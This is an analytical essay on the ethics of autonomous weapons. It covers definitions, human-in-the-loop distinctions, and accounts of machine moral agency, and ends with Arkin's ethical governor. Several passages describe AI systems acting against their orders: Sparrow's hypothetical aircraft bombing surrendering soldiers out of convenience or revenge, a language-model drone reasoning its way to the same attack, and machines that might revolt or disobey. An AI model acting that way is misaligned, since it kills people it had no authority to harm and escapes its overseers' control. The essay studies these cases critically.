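# Moral Agency and Autonomous Weapons: Amoral Machines, Immoral Uses and Human Judgement in Killing

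## What autonomous weapons do and the terms of the argument

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. A soldier with a rifle chooses the person to shoot, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon makes a more general choice, perhaps of an area, a time window and a target description, and the weapon's sensors and software determine the rest. The launcher may therefore not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", but they tend to look like missiles, gun turrets or small aircraft rather than humanoid robots, and some contain no artificial intelligence.

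In ordinary warfare, somebody judges, well or badly, that using force against a particular target is acceptable at that moment. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no one who makes that judgement about the target it hits. The moral argument among philosophers, lawyers and soldiers is about whether a machine could make the judgement instead, and how much it matters if no one does. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade over whether the weapons need their own treaty, and in November 2026 they agreed only to keep working on the issue for another two years.

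### Two definitions and a dispute

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape, movement or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing to attack.

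The Pentagon's definition is close to this. Its January 2023 directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. To engage a target is to attack it. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

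Both definitions classify weapons by function, and neither requires a weapon to be clever, to learn, or to be unpredictable. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this makes the definitions far too broad. Landmines qualify, as do missiles that home in on enemy radar, which armies have had for decades. Read literally, the Pentagon's definition also covers attack dogs and even human soldiers, who select and engage targets without further input from anybody. Lundgren and Wood add a chatbot that picks out foreign social media users and sends them propaganda. That example is weaker because the Red Cross definition requires the application of force, which excludes the chatbot.

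Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could properly test a weapon that rewrites itself, so this definition would make autonomous weapons illegal in advance of any argument. Their objection goes too far, because Taddeo and Blanchard make the rewriting optional, and the change they do require, in internal states, happens in any computer as it runs.

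Lundgren and Wood themselves propose a base definition that can be extended for different purposes. The base covers "machine-based" weapon systems that, when they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A treaty drafter or an engineer then adds the details they need, such as how autonomous the weapon is, in which functions, whether it attacks people or objects, and whether its makers meant it to kill. This approach seems right for drafting. It would also help with the wording that the UN's group of governmental experts agreed in September 2026, which speaks of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood point out that a system that only shoots down missiles can also do that if the debris falls on a town.

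The broad definition is adequate for a moral inquiry because it isolates the feature that the moral arguments depend on, which is that no person has chosen the specific target of the attack.

### From targeting software to landmines

An attack is a sequence of steps, which American planners list as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Engineers can automate any of them. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, gives as examples tracking and identifying possible targets, prioritizing them, deciding when to fire and guiding the munition in its final approach. A weapon therefore rarely has a single level of autonomy. A more useful measure for ethics is how much a person has decided about the particular target when a human last acts.

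On that measure, decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, leaves the most to people, at least in principle. Israel describes its own targeting software this way, saying that analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

Some drones can finish an attack after jamming has cut their radio link. Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on whether the operator chose the target before the link failed. Ukraine's defence ministry says that with its new interceptor drones, the operator selects an incoming aircraft and orders the attack, and the drone then chases the aircraft. If the link fails during the chase, the drone is still pursuing a target that a person chose. A drone that loses its link and then searches for a different target is an autonomous weapon, though the two might look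 identical from the ground. The Department of Defense made the same distinction in an earlier version of its directive. Under that version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses communications must not select targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 falls just beyond that line. Russian operators sent a drone towards a gas station, and its onboard software chose the exact aim point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The software could recognise objects such as propane tanks. On the way to the gas station, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three.

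The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials, outside experts and the wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. The physical evidence is fairly good, though. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the aircraft had no antennas for remote control, and that investigators found unencrypted code showing which categories of object the system would attack. The machine did not select the three people who died, which complicates the moral argument. People chose to attack a gas station in a city, the software selected a tank, and a navigation failure caused the deaths.

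Ship-defence guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx detect incoming missiles and fast aircraft and fire at them without human input. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, classes them as fully autonomous, while the more famous Predator and Reaper drones are at most semi-autonomous because a human operator has to make the targeting decisions. The guns trouble people less than most weapons on this scale because the crew decides when to switch them on, their usual targets are objects, and little else approaches a warship at that speed.

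A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. With some models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. Others search for targets on their own. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) already described a US Air Force project for a munition that would search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles, and choose among three warhead settings for each. Russia has used a loitering munition called the V2U in combat since February 2025, and Tom's Hardware mentions months of trials in which it chose its own targets.

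The landmine is at the far end of the scale. Whoever buries it chooses the place, but the victim's footstep sets it off, perhaps years after the war is over. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive on autonomy, according to GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon System*, but they fit the functional definition. They also show that the scale has little to do with intelligence, since they are the crudest devices on it and leave the most undecided.

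### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort these arrangements by the human's role in a "loop", the cycle from spotting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, gives the example of a pistol, which does not fire until somebody pulls the trigger. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in, as a driver can when using cruise control. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets on its own after activation.

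The labels are useful but imprecise. Suppose an automatic sentry gun fires at anything moving inside a fenced zone and has an off switch. A guard who could reach the switch is perhaps on the loop, but if the gun fires within a second of detecting movement, the guard has little chance to intervene. *Warfare* concludes that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is generally one of degree. It also calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, whereas the Pentagon counts even a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without the operator's input. Outlook India notes that the labels are not agreed legal categories.

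They also give a misleading picture of policy. The United States has no rule that a human must be in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often speak of one. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine anticipates a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the older vocabulary, this is a move from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop".

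### Three legal rules and some moral vocabulary

The laws of war (also known as international humanitarian law) bind the people who use a weapon, whatever the weapon is. Three of these laws come up constantly in this debate. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians.

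Suppose an army truck full of shells parks beside a street market at noon. Under the principle of distinction, the attacker may target the truck but not the stallholders. Proportionality may rule out attacking the truck too, if the attack would kill too many shoppers to destroy too few shells. Under the duty to take precautions, the attacker must check that the truck carries shells and, if the attack can wait, hold off until the market has closed.

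A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. Most adults are moral agents. Something amoral, such as a flood, lacks any capacity for moral judgement and is neither virtuous nor vicious, even if it drowns a village. "Immoral" means wrong by moral standards, and calling an agent immoral implies that it could have judged and acted better. Someone who opens a dam to drown a village acts immorally, although the water is amoral. Burying a landmine on the path to a school is likewise immoral even though the landmine is amoral, so calling a weapon amoral does not excuse anyone for how it is used.

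The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion, because philosophers and engineers mean different things by it. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being governs itself and makes real choices. In engineering, an autonomous machine only has to carry out a task independently. Lundgren and Wood quote the political theorist Heather Roff, for whom machine autonomy is "merely the ability to act in the world" without anyone immediately directing the action. They go further and say it should be settled that machines execute processes and never make decisions in any morally relevant sense. Many people would not regard that as settled, but it is a useful warning that a weapon's "decision" often means no more than it does when a thermostat "decides" to turn on the heating.

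A similar confusion arises when writers call these weapons robot soldiers. Wood objects that this mixes up the rules for weapons, which bind the people who build and use them, with the rules for combatants, which bind the combatants themselves. If an autonomous weapon is a weapon, asking whether it obeyed the law makes no more sense than asking whether a shell did. This objection is fair for anything on the scale above, but it may not hold for every machine that somebody could one day build, as Wood allows.

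### The surrendering column

In a 2007 paper, Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have put down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender, and they pose no immediate threat.

Sparrow specifies that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine acted with full knowledge of the situation and of what the bombs would do. It also had reasons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted to frighten other troops who were looking on, test its weapons, or take revenge for robots that the enemy had recently destroyed. None of these would justify the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be put on trial, and argues that it should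 not be the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, call this the most important argument against such weapons, but reject it.

It matters a great deal that Sparrow's imagined aircraft understands the surrender and bombs anyway. An ordinary loitering munition might bomb the same column because its software matches the outline of military trucks and has no category for a white flag. That would be a terrible failure by the people who built it and sent it there, but the machine would have shown nothing like cruelty. The Zaporizhzhia drone, with its list of objects to recognise, falls far short of the imagined aircraft. Sparrow himself holds that weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. An argument that works for the imagined aircraft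 may therefore fail for the weapons that armies now have, and vice versa.

Three questions about the column are easy to confuse. One is whether the aircraft is a moral agent. If it is, it has murdered the soldiers. If it is amoral, only people can be responsible for any wrongdoing, assuming anyone is.

Whether the decision can be defended is a separate question, which can be answered without knowing what made the decision, just as a teacher can mark an exam with the name covered. Bombing the column cannot be defended. On another day the same aircraft, whether or not it is a moral agent, might make a defensible choice by attacking the target that a conscientious officer would have chosen.

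That still leaves the question of whether people may delegate the decision at all. An officer who tossed a coin to choose between shelling a barracks and shelling a hospital would have done wrong even if the result was the barracks. It is harder to say whether an officer would do wrong by leaving the choice to a machine that reliably picked the barracks.

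## Whether an autonomous weapon can be a moral agent

Few philosophers think today's autonomous weapons are full moral agents, but philosophers disagree about what the weapons lack. The answer affects whether future weapons could be moral agents. Engineers may well be able to give them better reasoning or more flexible behaviour, but nobody knows how to build a machine that feels pain, or how to tell whether a machine does.

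### Three ways of being amoral

A landmine is amoral because it does not act in the ordinary sense of the word; the victim sets it off. Some philosophers use "act" more broadly. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, counts anything as an agent if its structure gives it certain capacities. Acids qualify because they can dissolve other materials, and planets because they can orbit suns. A mine presumably would too. But Zárdai does not hold acids responsible for anything, so calling a mine an agent in this sense matters little morally.

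A wolf acts when it sees a sheep and chases it, but it cannot recognise the sheep's suffering as a reason to stop, so nobody calls it wicked. Some philosophers think that psychopaths are amoral in a similar way. Psychopaths can reason, plan and report what other people consider wrong, but they feel no guilt or sympathy. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, draws on the philosopher Neil Levy to argue that they are not full moral agents. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, thinks they may be bad moral agents, who understand moral concepts but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to comply. If that is right, a psychopath who kills is immoral rather than amoral. This disagreement matters for machines because they could also combine high intelligence with a complete absence of sympathy.

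A system can also follow moral rules without understanding them. A robot with the rule "do not fire at anyone showing a white flag" may hold its fire when it should without grasping what surrender is or why it matters. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that even a machine that acted on the correct moral theory would not thereby be making moral judgements. Someone who makes a moral judgement can ask whether what the theory recommends is right, but a machine that only calculates which action maximises welfare cannot ask whether it ought to maximise welfare.

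Writers draw very different conclusions from the idea that machines are amoral, whether or not they use the word, but none of these conclusions follows from amorality alone. Véliz concludes that people bear full responsibility for what their machines do. Zárdai concludes that no such machine should choose and kill people without a human operator in control. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Semler cites, thinks that weapons without fear or frustration might behave more ethically than soldiers. A looser conclusion, familiar from arguments about guns, is that an amoral weapon cannot be wrong.

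### Three weapons to test

A simple example of an autonomous weapon is a loitering munition with a target classifier, which is software that has learned from labelled pictures to score how closely an object resembles, say, an armoured vehicle. The munition attacks anything that scores above 0.9.

The second design is a ground robot that fires only if every one of its written rules permits it. It checks whether the target is a combatant, whether he is surrendering, and whether the expected civilian harm would exceed the limit for the mission. Arkin proposed a design of this general kind.

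In the third design, a language model receives descriptions of the scene from a drone's sensors, along with the commander's orders and the laws of war. The model writes a few paragraphs of reasoning that end in "attack" or "hold", and the drone acts on that output.

### Evil without responsibility

The least demanding test of moral agency comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. It requires a system to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can also change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. It does not need free will or mental states, so Floridi and Sanders call their subject "mind-less morality" and count animals and organisations as possible moral agents.

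Floridi and Sanders propose judging whether such an agent is good or evil by a threshold on features that an observer can measure. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold is no civilian deaths in any strike, a weapon that kills a civilian in one strike out of ten thousand is evil, and so is a conscientious pilot with the same record. Floridi and Sanders can accept this departure from the usual meaning of "evil" because their moral agents need not be responsible for anything. As Véliz reports their view, an agent is "accountable" for a harm if it is the source of that harm, while responsibility also requires the right intentional states, meaning mental states such as beliefs and intentions.

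In *Artificial Evil*, the same two philosophers start from the traditional distinction between moral evil, such as torture, which people do, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. They argue that autonomous software has revealed a new, hybrid class. This idea has some appeal for weapons, because a strike on the wrong building by a machine that nobody was directing seems unlike both a massacre and a landslide.

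Véliz replies that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target for praise or blame, so it makes no sense to do one without the other. This seems right as a point about ordinary language. An army can withdraw a weapon because it is dangerous, and calling the weapon evil adds nothing useful.

Another difficulty is that the three features depend on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, roughly the aspects of a system that an observer has decided to look at. If a classifier keeps learning during a campaign, someone who sees only its behaviour will notice that its rules for picking targets change. An engineer who can see the learning algorithm may say that it has followed one fixed rule throughout. According to *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter critical of the approach, Floridi and Sanders's moral agents are essentially systems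 viewed at a particular level. That is a strange account of moral agency, since whether a person committed a murder does not depend on how closely anyone looked at their brain.

### Moral agency in a functional sense

Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, requires more of an agent and begins with the example of a chess program. The program selects the information relevant to the game, works out which moves are allowed, and calculates which is most promising. Its behaviour is directed at a goal and well suited to reaching it.

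Misselhorn rejects the objection that the programmers choose a game-playing program's moves, because they could not say which move it will make in a given position and it plays far better than they do. One could still object that the software determines every move. But if the laws of nature determine everything, something similar is true of people, and Misselhorn does not think this would stop them from being agents.

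Misselhorn calls a machine a moral agent in a functional sense if it can recognise features of a situation as morally relevant and respond by applying the appropriate norm. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, does the right thing for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. A functional moral agent does better than the shopkeeper, because moral information produces its behaviour. It still falls short of Kant's ideal of acting out of duty, since it has no will of its own and no inclinations to overcome.

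Misselhorn acknowledges that this kind of agency is limited. The machine feels neither compassion nor guilt. It lacks consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things), so it is not responsible for what it does. Its status as a moral agent also depends on people being there to interpret its output. One of Misselhorn's examples is a chatbot that recognises when a user is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out while the chatbot was still running, it would cease to be a moral agent, whereas the last surviving human would still be one.

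The chess argument shows that the programmers did not choose the move, but not that the program did. Nobody chooses where a roulette ball lands either. Misselhorn can rightly answer that a roulette wheel, unlike a chess program, has no goal, and it makes sense to say that the program selects its moves. It is much less clear that selecting is enough for moral agency. The chatbot example suggests that it is not, because a person's moral agency would not vanish if everyone else died.

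### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no conscious experience. Véliz defines a moral zombie as a creature that acts just as human moral agents do, giving to charity or betraying its friends, while feeling nothing. Algorithms are a partial version of this, since they match people in some tasks only. Véliz argues that neither can be a moral agent, roughly as follows:

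1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself and respond to moral reasons, so that others can hold it to account.
2. A consideration is a moral reason for someone only if it matters to them and they understand its significance.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel, and such a being cannot understand what it is to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

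Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping because it has been instructed to. The strain on the person's arms is not a reason for the robot, Véliz argues, because it has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. Similarly, a killer robot "cannot become a pacifist" after considering the consequences of its actions, because it can neither believe in its purpose nor question it.

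The philosopher James Moor distinguished explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out solutions, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Misselhorn's functional agents are explicit ethical agents but not full ones. Véliz thinks the two categories are the same, because an agent must be able to feel in order to identify moral problems and respond adequately to them.

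The third step is the controversial one. In reply, Semler argues that consciousness isn't necessary for any of four capacities that moral agency seems to require: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. People already do some of these things without any particular feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and use that belief when packing a passport, without the belief feeling like anything.

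Pain is a harder case. Semler argues that a being could know a great deal about pain without having felt any, including that those who feel it want it to stop and that causing it is bad. That would be enough for the being to know its obligations. Similarly, people understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like, and someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally.

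Véliz can reply that everyone in these examples has felt something. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but still knows what pain is. Semler concedes this and admits that the possibility of moral understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative, since no such being exists. Semler aims to shift the burden of proof to those who think a small amount of feeling is essential. They should explain how knowing one's own toothache could help someone understand, say, depression, and why knowledge about suffering could not do the same.

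Neither side has a decisive argument, but Semler's challenge is fair, and it means that a weapon's feeling nothing does not by itself settle whether it can be a moral agent.

### Executing a process

Wood and Lundgren share the simplest view, that machines execute processes and make no real decisions. Wood (2026) adds that this holds for probabilistic as well as deterministic processes, and calls what autonomous systems do "action-outputs" rather than actions.

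Wood's example is a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office. A visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. The owner has wronged the colleague, perhaps just by being forgetful. Nobody would say that the thermostat has, even though it did something complicated that its owner did not foresee in detail.

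The example is convincing about thermostats, but it does not show that no machine could make a decision. Wood does not try to prove that, and simply assumes that systems that exist now or are likely in the near future cannot make decisions. Wood and Rebera (2026) go further in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, holding that machines cannot be said to "decide", "choose" or "act" from a philosophical, ethical, legal or technical standpoint. But a brain also executes processes, so someone who takes this view needs to say what else human decisions involve.

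Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, cannot authentically shape how they engage with the world, and cannot reflect critically on themselves. They do not rule out that a future system might overcome these limits.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each account to the three weapons. Except for Misselhorn's verdict on the rule-governed robot, the entries are inferences from the accounts, because the philosophers did not assess these designs.

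| Is it a moral agent? | Munition with classifier | Rule-governed robot | Drone with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Only if it keeps learning in use | Probably not, if its rules are fixed | Probably |
| Misselhorn | No | Yes, in a functional sense | Yes, in a functional sense, if its moral reasoning determines what it does |
| Véliz | No | No | No, unless it can feel |
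| Semler | No | No | Unclear |
| Wood | No | No | No |

The first two rows show almost opposite results for the simpler weapons. On Floridi and Sanders's test, a munition that keeps learning to recognise trucks can be a moral agent, even though it has no information about right and wrong. A robot that checks every shot against the laws of war is not a moral agent if it cannot change its rules. Misselhorn's test gives the opposite result in both cases, which seems closer to what most people would mean by a moral agent, if they would call either machine one.

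The robot fails Semler's test because following a moral rulebook doesn't require understanding anything in it. Semler suggests that an agent that understands why an act is wrong should be able to follow an explanation, give one in its own words, and draw the right conclusions in similar but new cases. The robot can do none of this. If an enemy soldier surrendered in a way the rules did not mention, the robot could not work out that the same reason applied.

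The disagreement matters most for the drone. Its language model's internal settings may stay fixed during a mission, but earlier input changes its later responses, so someone observing its behaviour could call it adaptable. It can also produce the kind of explanations Semler asks for.

### Whether fluent moral reasoning changes the verdicts

Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. As a description of behaviour, this is out of date. People often change language models' answers by arguing with them, and the models sometimes refuse requests on moral grounds. A current language model would also have no trouble with Véliz's example of a machine that refuses to vaccinate children because its programmer, wanting it to avoid causing suffering, told it not to make people cry.

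Véliz's main argument still holds, however. A moral zombie by definition behaves like a person, so its eloquence could not show that it feels anything. Fluent reasoning does not change Wood's verdict either, because the paragraphs that the drone's model writes are also the output of a probabilistic process.

A separate argument by Wood and Rebera is open to challenge. They argue that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that nobody can write down as rules, and that if anyone could, engineers would probably have built those rules into the machines. But language models learned to discuss surrender from examples rather than from written rules. The difficulty of codifying moral judgement is therefore a much stronger objection to the rule-governed robot than to the drone.

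Semler counts fluent reasoning as relevant evidence but warns that using moral words accurately may not amount to having the concepts. Semler also requires that an agent would have acted differently if the moral reasons had been different. An engineer could test this by giving the drone's model a description of the column with the soldiers' hands raised, and then the same description with their rifles raised. The decision should change. The engineer could then alter the soldiers' nationality or the order of the sentences, and the decision should stay the same. If it changes with the nationality, the moral reasoning on the screen is probably not driving the weapon.

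Passing the experiment would still leave room for doubt, because the model might reach "hold" in some other way and produce a justification to match. People do this too and are still moral agents, so this objection cannot be decisive.

Sparks raises a different worry, that a machine that learned to predict human moral verdicts would copy imperfect people from a particular time and place, and could not step back from its own motivations. Someone could say the same of a language model that learned from human writing. But children also learn their first moral views from imperfect people and can still become moral agents, since they can later criticise what they learned and change how they live as a result. A language model can write criticism of its own instructions, but it is much harder to know whether that criticism reflects a lasting capacity to change its aims or only an ability to write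 criticism.

Suppose the drone's model writes that the drone should attack the surrendering column because guarding prisoners would slow the advance. This is one of the motives Sparrow gave his imagined aircraft in 2007, when it was science fiction. A language model could write that sentence today. On Misselhorn's account, the drone would have acted wrongly in a functional sense without being responsible for it. For Véliz and Wood, the drone would be a tool that had produced a terrible output. On Semler's account, the drone could be amoral or immoral, depending on whether it understood what the soldiers were doing and why that mattered, which its written reasons alone could not show.

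### From "amoral" to "not wrong"

Suppose an army builds a munition to hunt civilians. Its engineers train the classifier on pictures of people queuing for bread and children walking to school, and a commander launches it over a city. The munition is amoral on nearly every account, but that doesn't excuse the people responsible, just as a landmine's amorality doesn't excuse whoever lays it on the path to a school. The engineers do wrong by designing the munition and the commander by launching it, even if it crashes in a field and hurts nobody.

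People probably make this mistake because they apply the word "wrong" to agents, to actions and, more loosely, to designs. Although the munition did nothing wrong, there may still have been something wrong with building it or with the plan it was part of.

A weapon's design can be wrong, as well as its use. Someone can use a pistol to commit murder or to defend a child, so it makes sense to reserve judgement until somebody uses it. A munition designed to hunt civilians has no such innocent use, at least if it works as intended, because attacking the people in its target profile is a crime. It seems reasonable to call this design morally bad while denying that the machine has a moral character, much as people can call a torture device vile without thinking it is cruel.

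Brey (2014) uses the term "moral factor" for a component of a network of people and things that has moral implications. An artefact can be a moral factor without being a moral agent. The term is most helpful when an artefact's moral role is less obvious. A classifier that mistakes farm trucks for army trucks is a moral factor, and so is a control screen that doesn't show how uncertain the classification is. Nobody intended either to kill a farmer, but anyone trying to prevent such deaths would have to examine both.

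Véliz warns against the opposite mistake of treating algorithms as moral agents, which would let the people who design, commission and supervise them escape responsibility. A manufacturer may excuse itself by saying that the weapon is only a tool and that everything depends on the user, while the user may blame the machine for choosing the target. The manufacturer's claim is true, at least of a simple weapon, but it does not excuse selling a weapon that could not tell the trucks apart.

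It is harder to say what has gone wrong when a well-tested weapon, built by careful engineers and sent out by a careful commander, kills a family through a fault nobody could have foreseen. An amoral machine cannot have acted immorally, and perhaps no person did either. Floridi and Sanders's hybrid category fits this case best. Such cases also lead philosophers to worry about a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

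The fact that a weapon is amoral also doesn't show, by itself, that using it is forbidden. A cruise missile is amoral, but hardly anyone thinks this alone makes it wrong to fire one. Zárdai agrees that automatic operation is uncontroversial if a human operator selects or confirms the target, or if no non-combatants or allies could be hurt. The objection to autonomous weapons also requires the premise that only a responsible agent should make decisions about killing people.

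### Whether a machine that could be immoral would have moral claims

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if others can wrong it. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Zárdai argues that a machine capable of immorality would be both, and that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to build autonomous weapons. If the machines are not much like human beings, they cannot make moral judgements as humans do and should not kill people on their own. If they are like human beings, it would be wrong to create them for war.

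The second half of the dilemma depends on what responsibility requires. A responsible agent has to pursue goals, weigh reasons, recognise when others are putting pressure on it, and understand praise and blame. Zárdai thinks it must also be able to care about things and feel empathy, and must know that it has something to lose. A machine with all these capacities could presumably suffer and be afraid. Sending it to kill and be destroyed would then be cruel, and its life would be barren, with none of the other purposes human soldiers have.

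The weak point is the link between being able to judge and being able to suffer. Zárdai assumes that a machine with the other capacities for responsibility would also be conscious, because several of them seem to involve experience. Véliz would agree, holding that only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can be a moral agent. Semler denies that a moral agent must be conscious. If Semler is right, and moral patients do have to be conscious, a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. It could commit murder but could not be harmed, and it is not obvious what punishing it would mean.

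In the Kantian tradition, persons deserve respect because they are rational agents who can act on moral reasons, and nobody may treat them merely as means to an end. A machine that could really understand why it should spare surrendering soldiers, and decide accordingly, might deserve that respect even if it felt nothing. Moral agency could therefore give a machine moral claims in two ways, either because it involves the capacity to suffer or because rational agency itself deserves respect. Anyone who denies that the machine has any moral claims has to rule out both.

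Moral claims would not automatically exempt the machine from war. Human soldiers have moral claims too, and most people think states may sometimes send them to fight. Zárdai replies that soldiers have lives before the army and usually after it, whereas these machines would exist only to fight. This is a persuasive argument against building machines solely for war, but it is less persuasive against using a machine that had a full life of its own and served for a few years. Zárdai sets that possibility aside as a separate question.

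An army would also have practical reasons to hesitate. Zárdai points out that machines with a human-like psychology might get bored, afraid, angry or tempted, or want to revolt or run away, and so lose much of their advantage over soldiers. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, thinks that a weapon with autonomy in the philosopher's sense would be too unpredictable to use, because it could disagree with its orders. A weapon that is autonomous only in the engineer's sense can mimic an agent but remains subject to its operator's will.

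Unpredictability is a strange objection to a moral agent, though, since armies expect human soldiers to refuse clearly criminal orders. An aircraft that could murder the surrendering column out of revenge could also refuse an order to bomb it. Its engineers might try to keep the refusals they approved of and remove the rest. On Bellaby's account, the more they succeeded, the less autonomy the aircraft would have and the more its decisions would be the engineers'.

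## Programming the laws of war and comparing machines with soldiers

An army could try to program restraint into a weapon without making it a moral agent. Ronald Arkin proposed this to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) describes the goal as robots that might act more humanely than people do under great stress.

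This goal doesn't require the robot to understand anything. A driver approaching a checkpoint wants the weapon there not to fire, and has little reason to care whether it understands why. If a machine with no moral understanding wrongly fires on fewer people than soldiers would in the same circumstances, its decisions look at least as defensible as theirs. Arkin asks only that such a machine do better than soldiers, not that it be perfect. The argument therefore depends on how well software can apply the laws of war compared with soldiers.

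### How the governor decides whether to fire

Arkin's team placed a component called the ethical governor between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running at a safe speed. When the robot's control software responds to sensor data by proposing an attack, such as bombing a group of vehicles, the governor either allows the attack or blocks it. In the team's demonstrations, the control software proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

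One part of the software turns sensor data, maps and mission details into true-or-false statements for the governor, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders have authorised attacks). Engineers write each rule as a combination of these statements. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property becomes "the target has been identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark". If both are true, the governor blocks the attack.

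That rule is a prohibition. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders about when forces may fight in a particular operation. The rules of engagement also supply obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor permits an attack only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military purpose.
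2. The robot's certainty about what the target is (λ) reaches the threshold for the mission (τ).
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. Some combination of weapon and release position would keep the expected civilian harm within the limit for that target.

The fourth condition is unusually strict. Most soldiers may attack a lawful target without a specific order, but this robot does not fire unless the mission requires the attack. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that this requirement helps establish who is responsible for the use of force, because people have to specify in advance which attacks they want.

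When a condition is not met, the robot withholds fire and reports the reason, so that the planning software or a commander can try something else. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and sends friendly forces a request to take them prisoner. An aircraft with this rule would spare Sparrow's surrendering column if its sensors could recognise a surrender.

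For the fifth condition, the software searches for an acceptable weapon and release position. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tests every release position from which the weapon would work. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition. For each of the others, it estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot doesn't attack.

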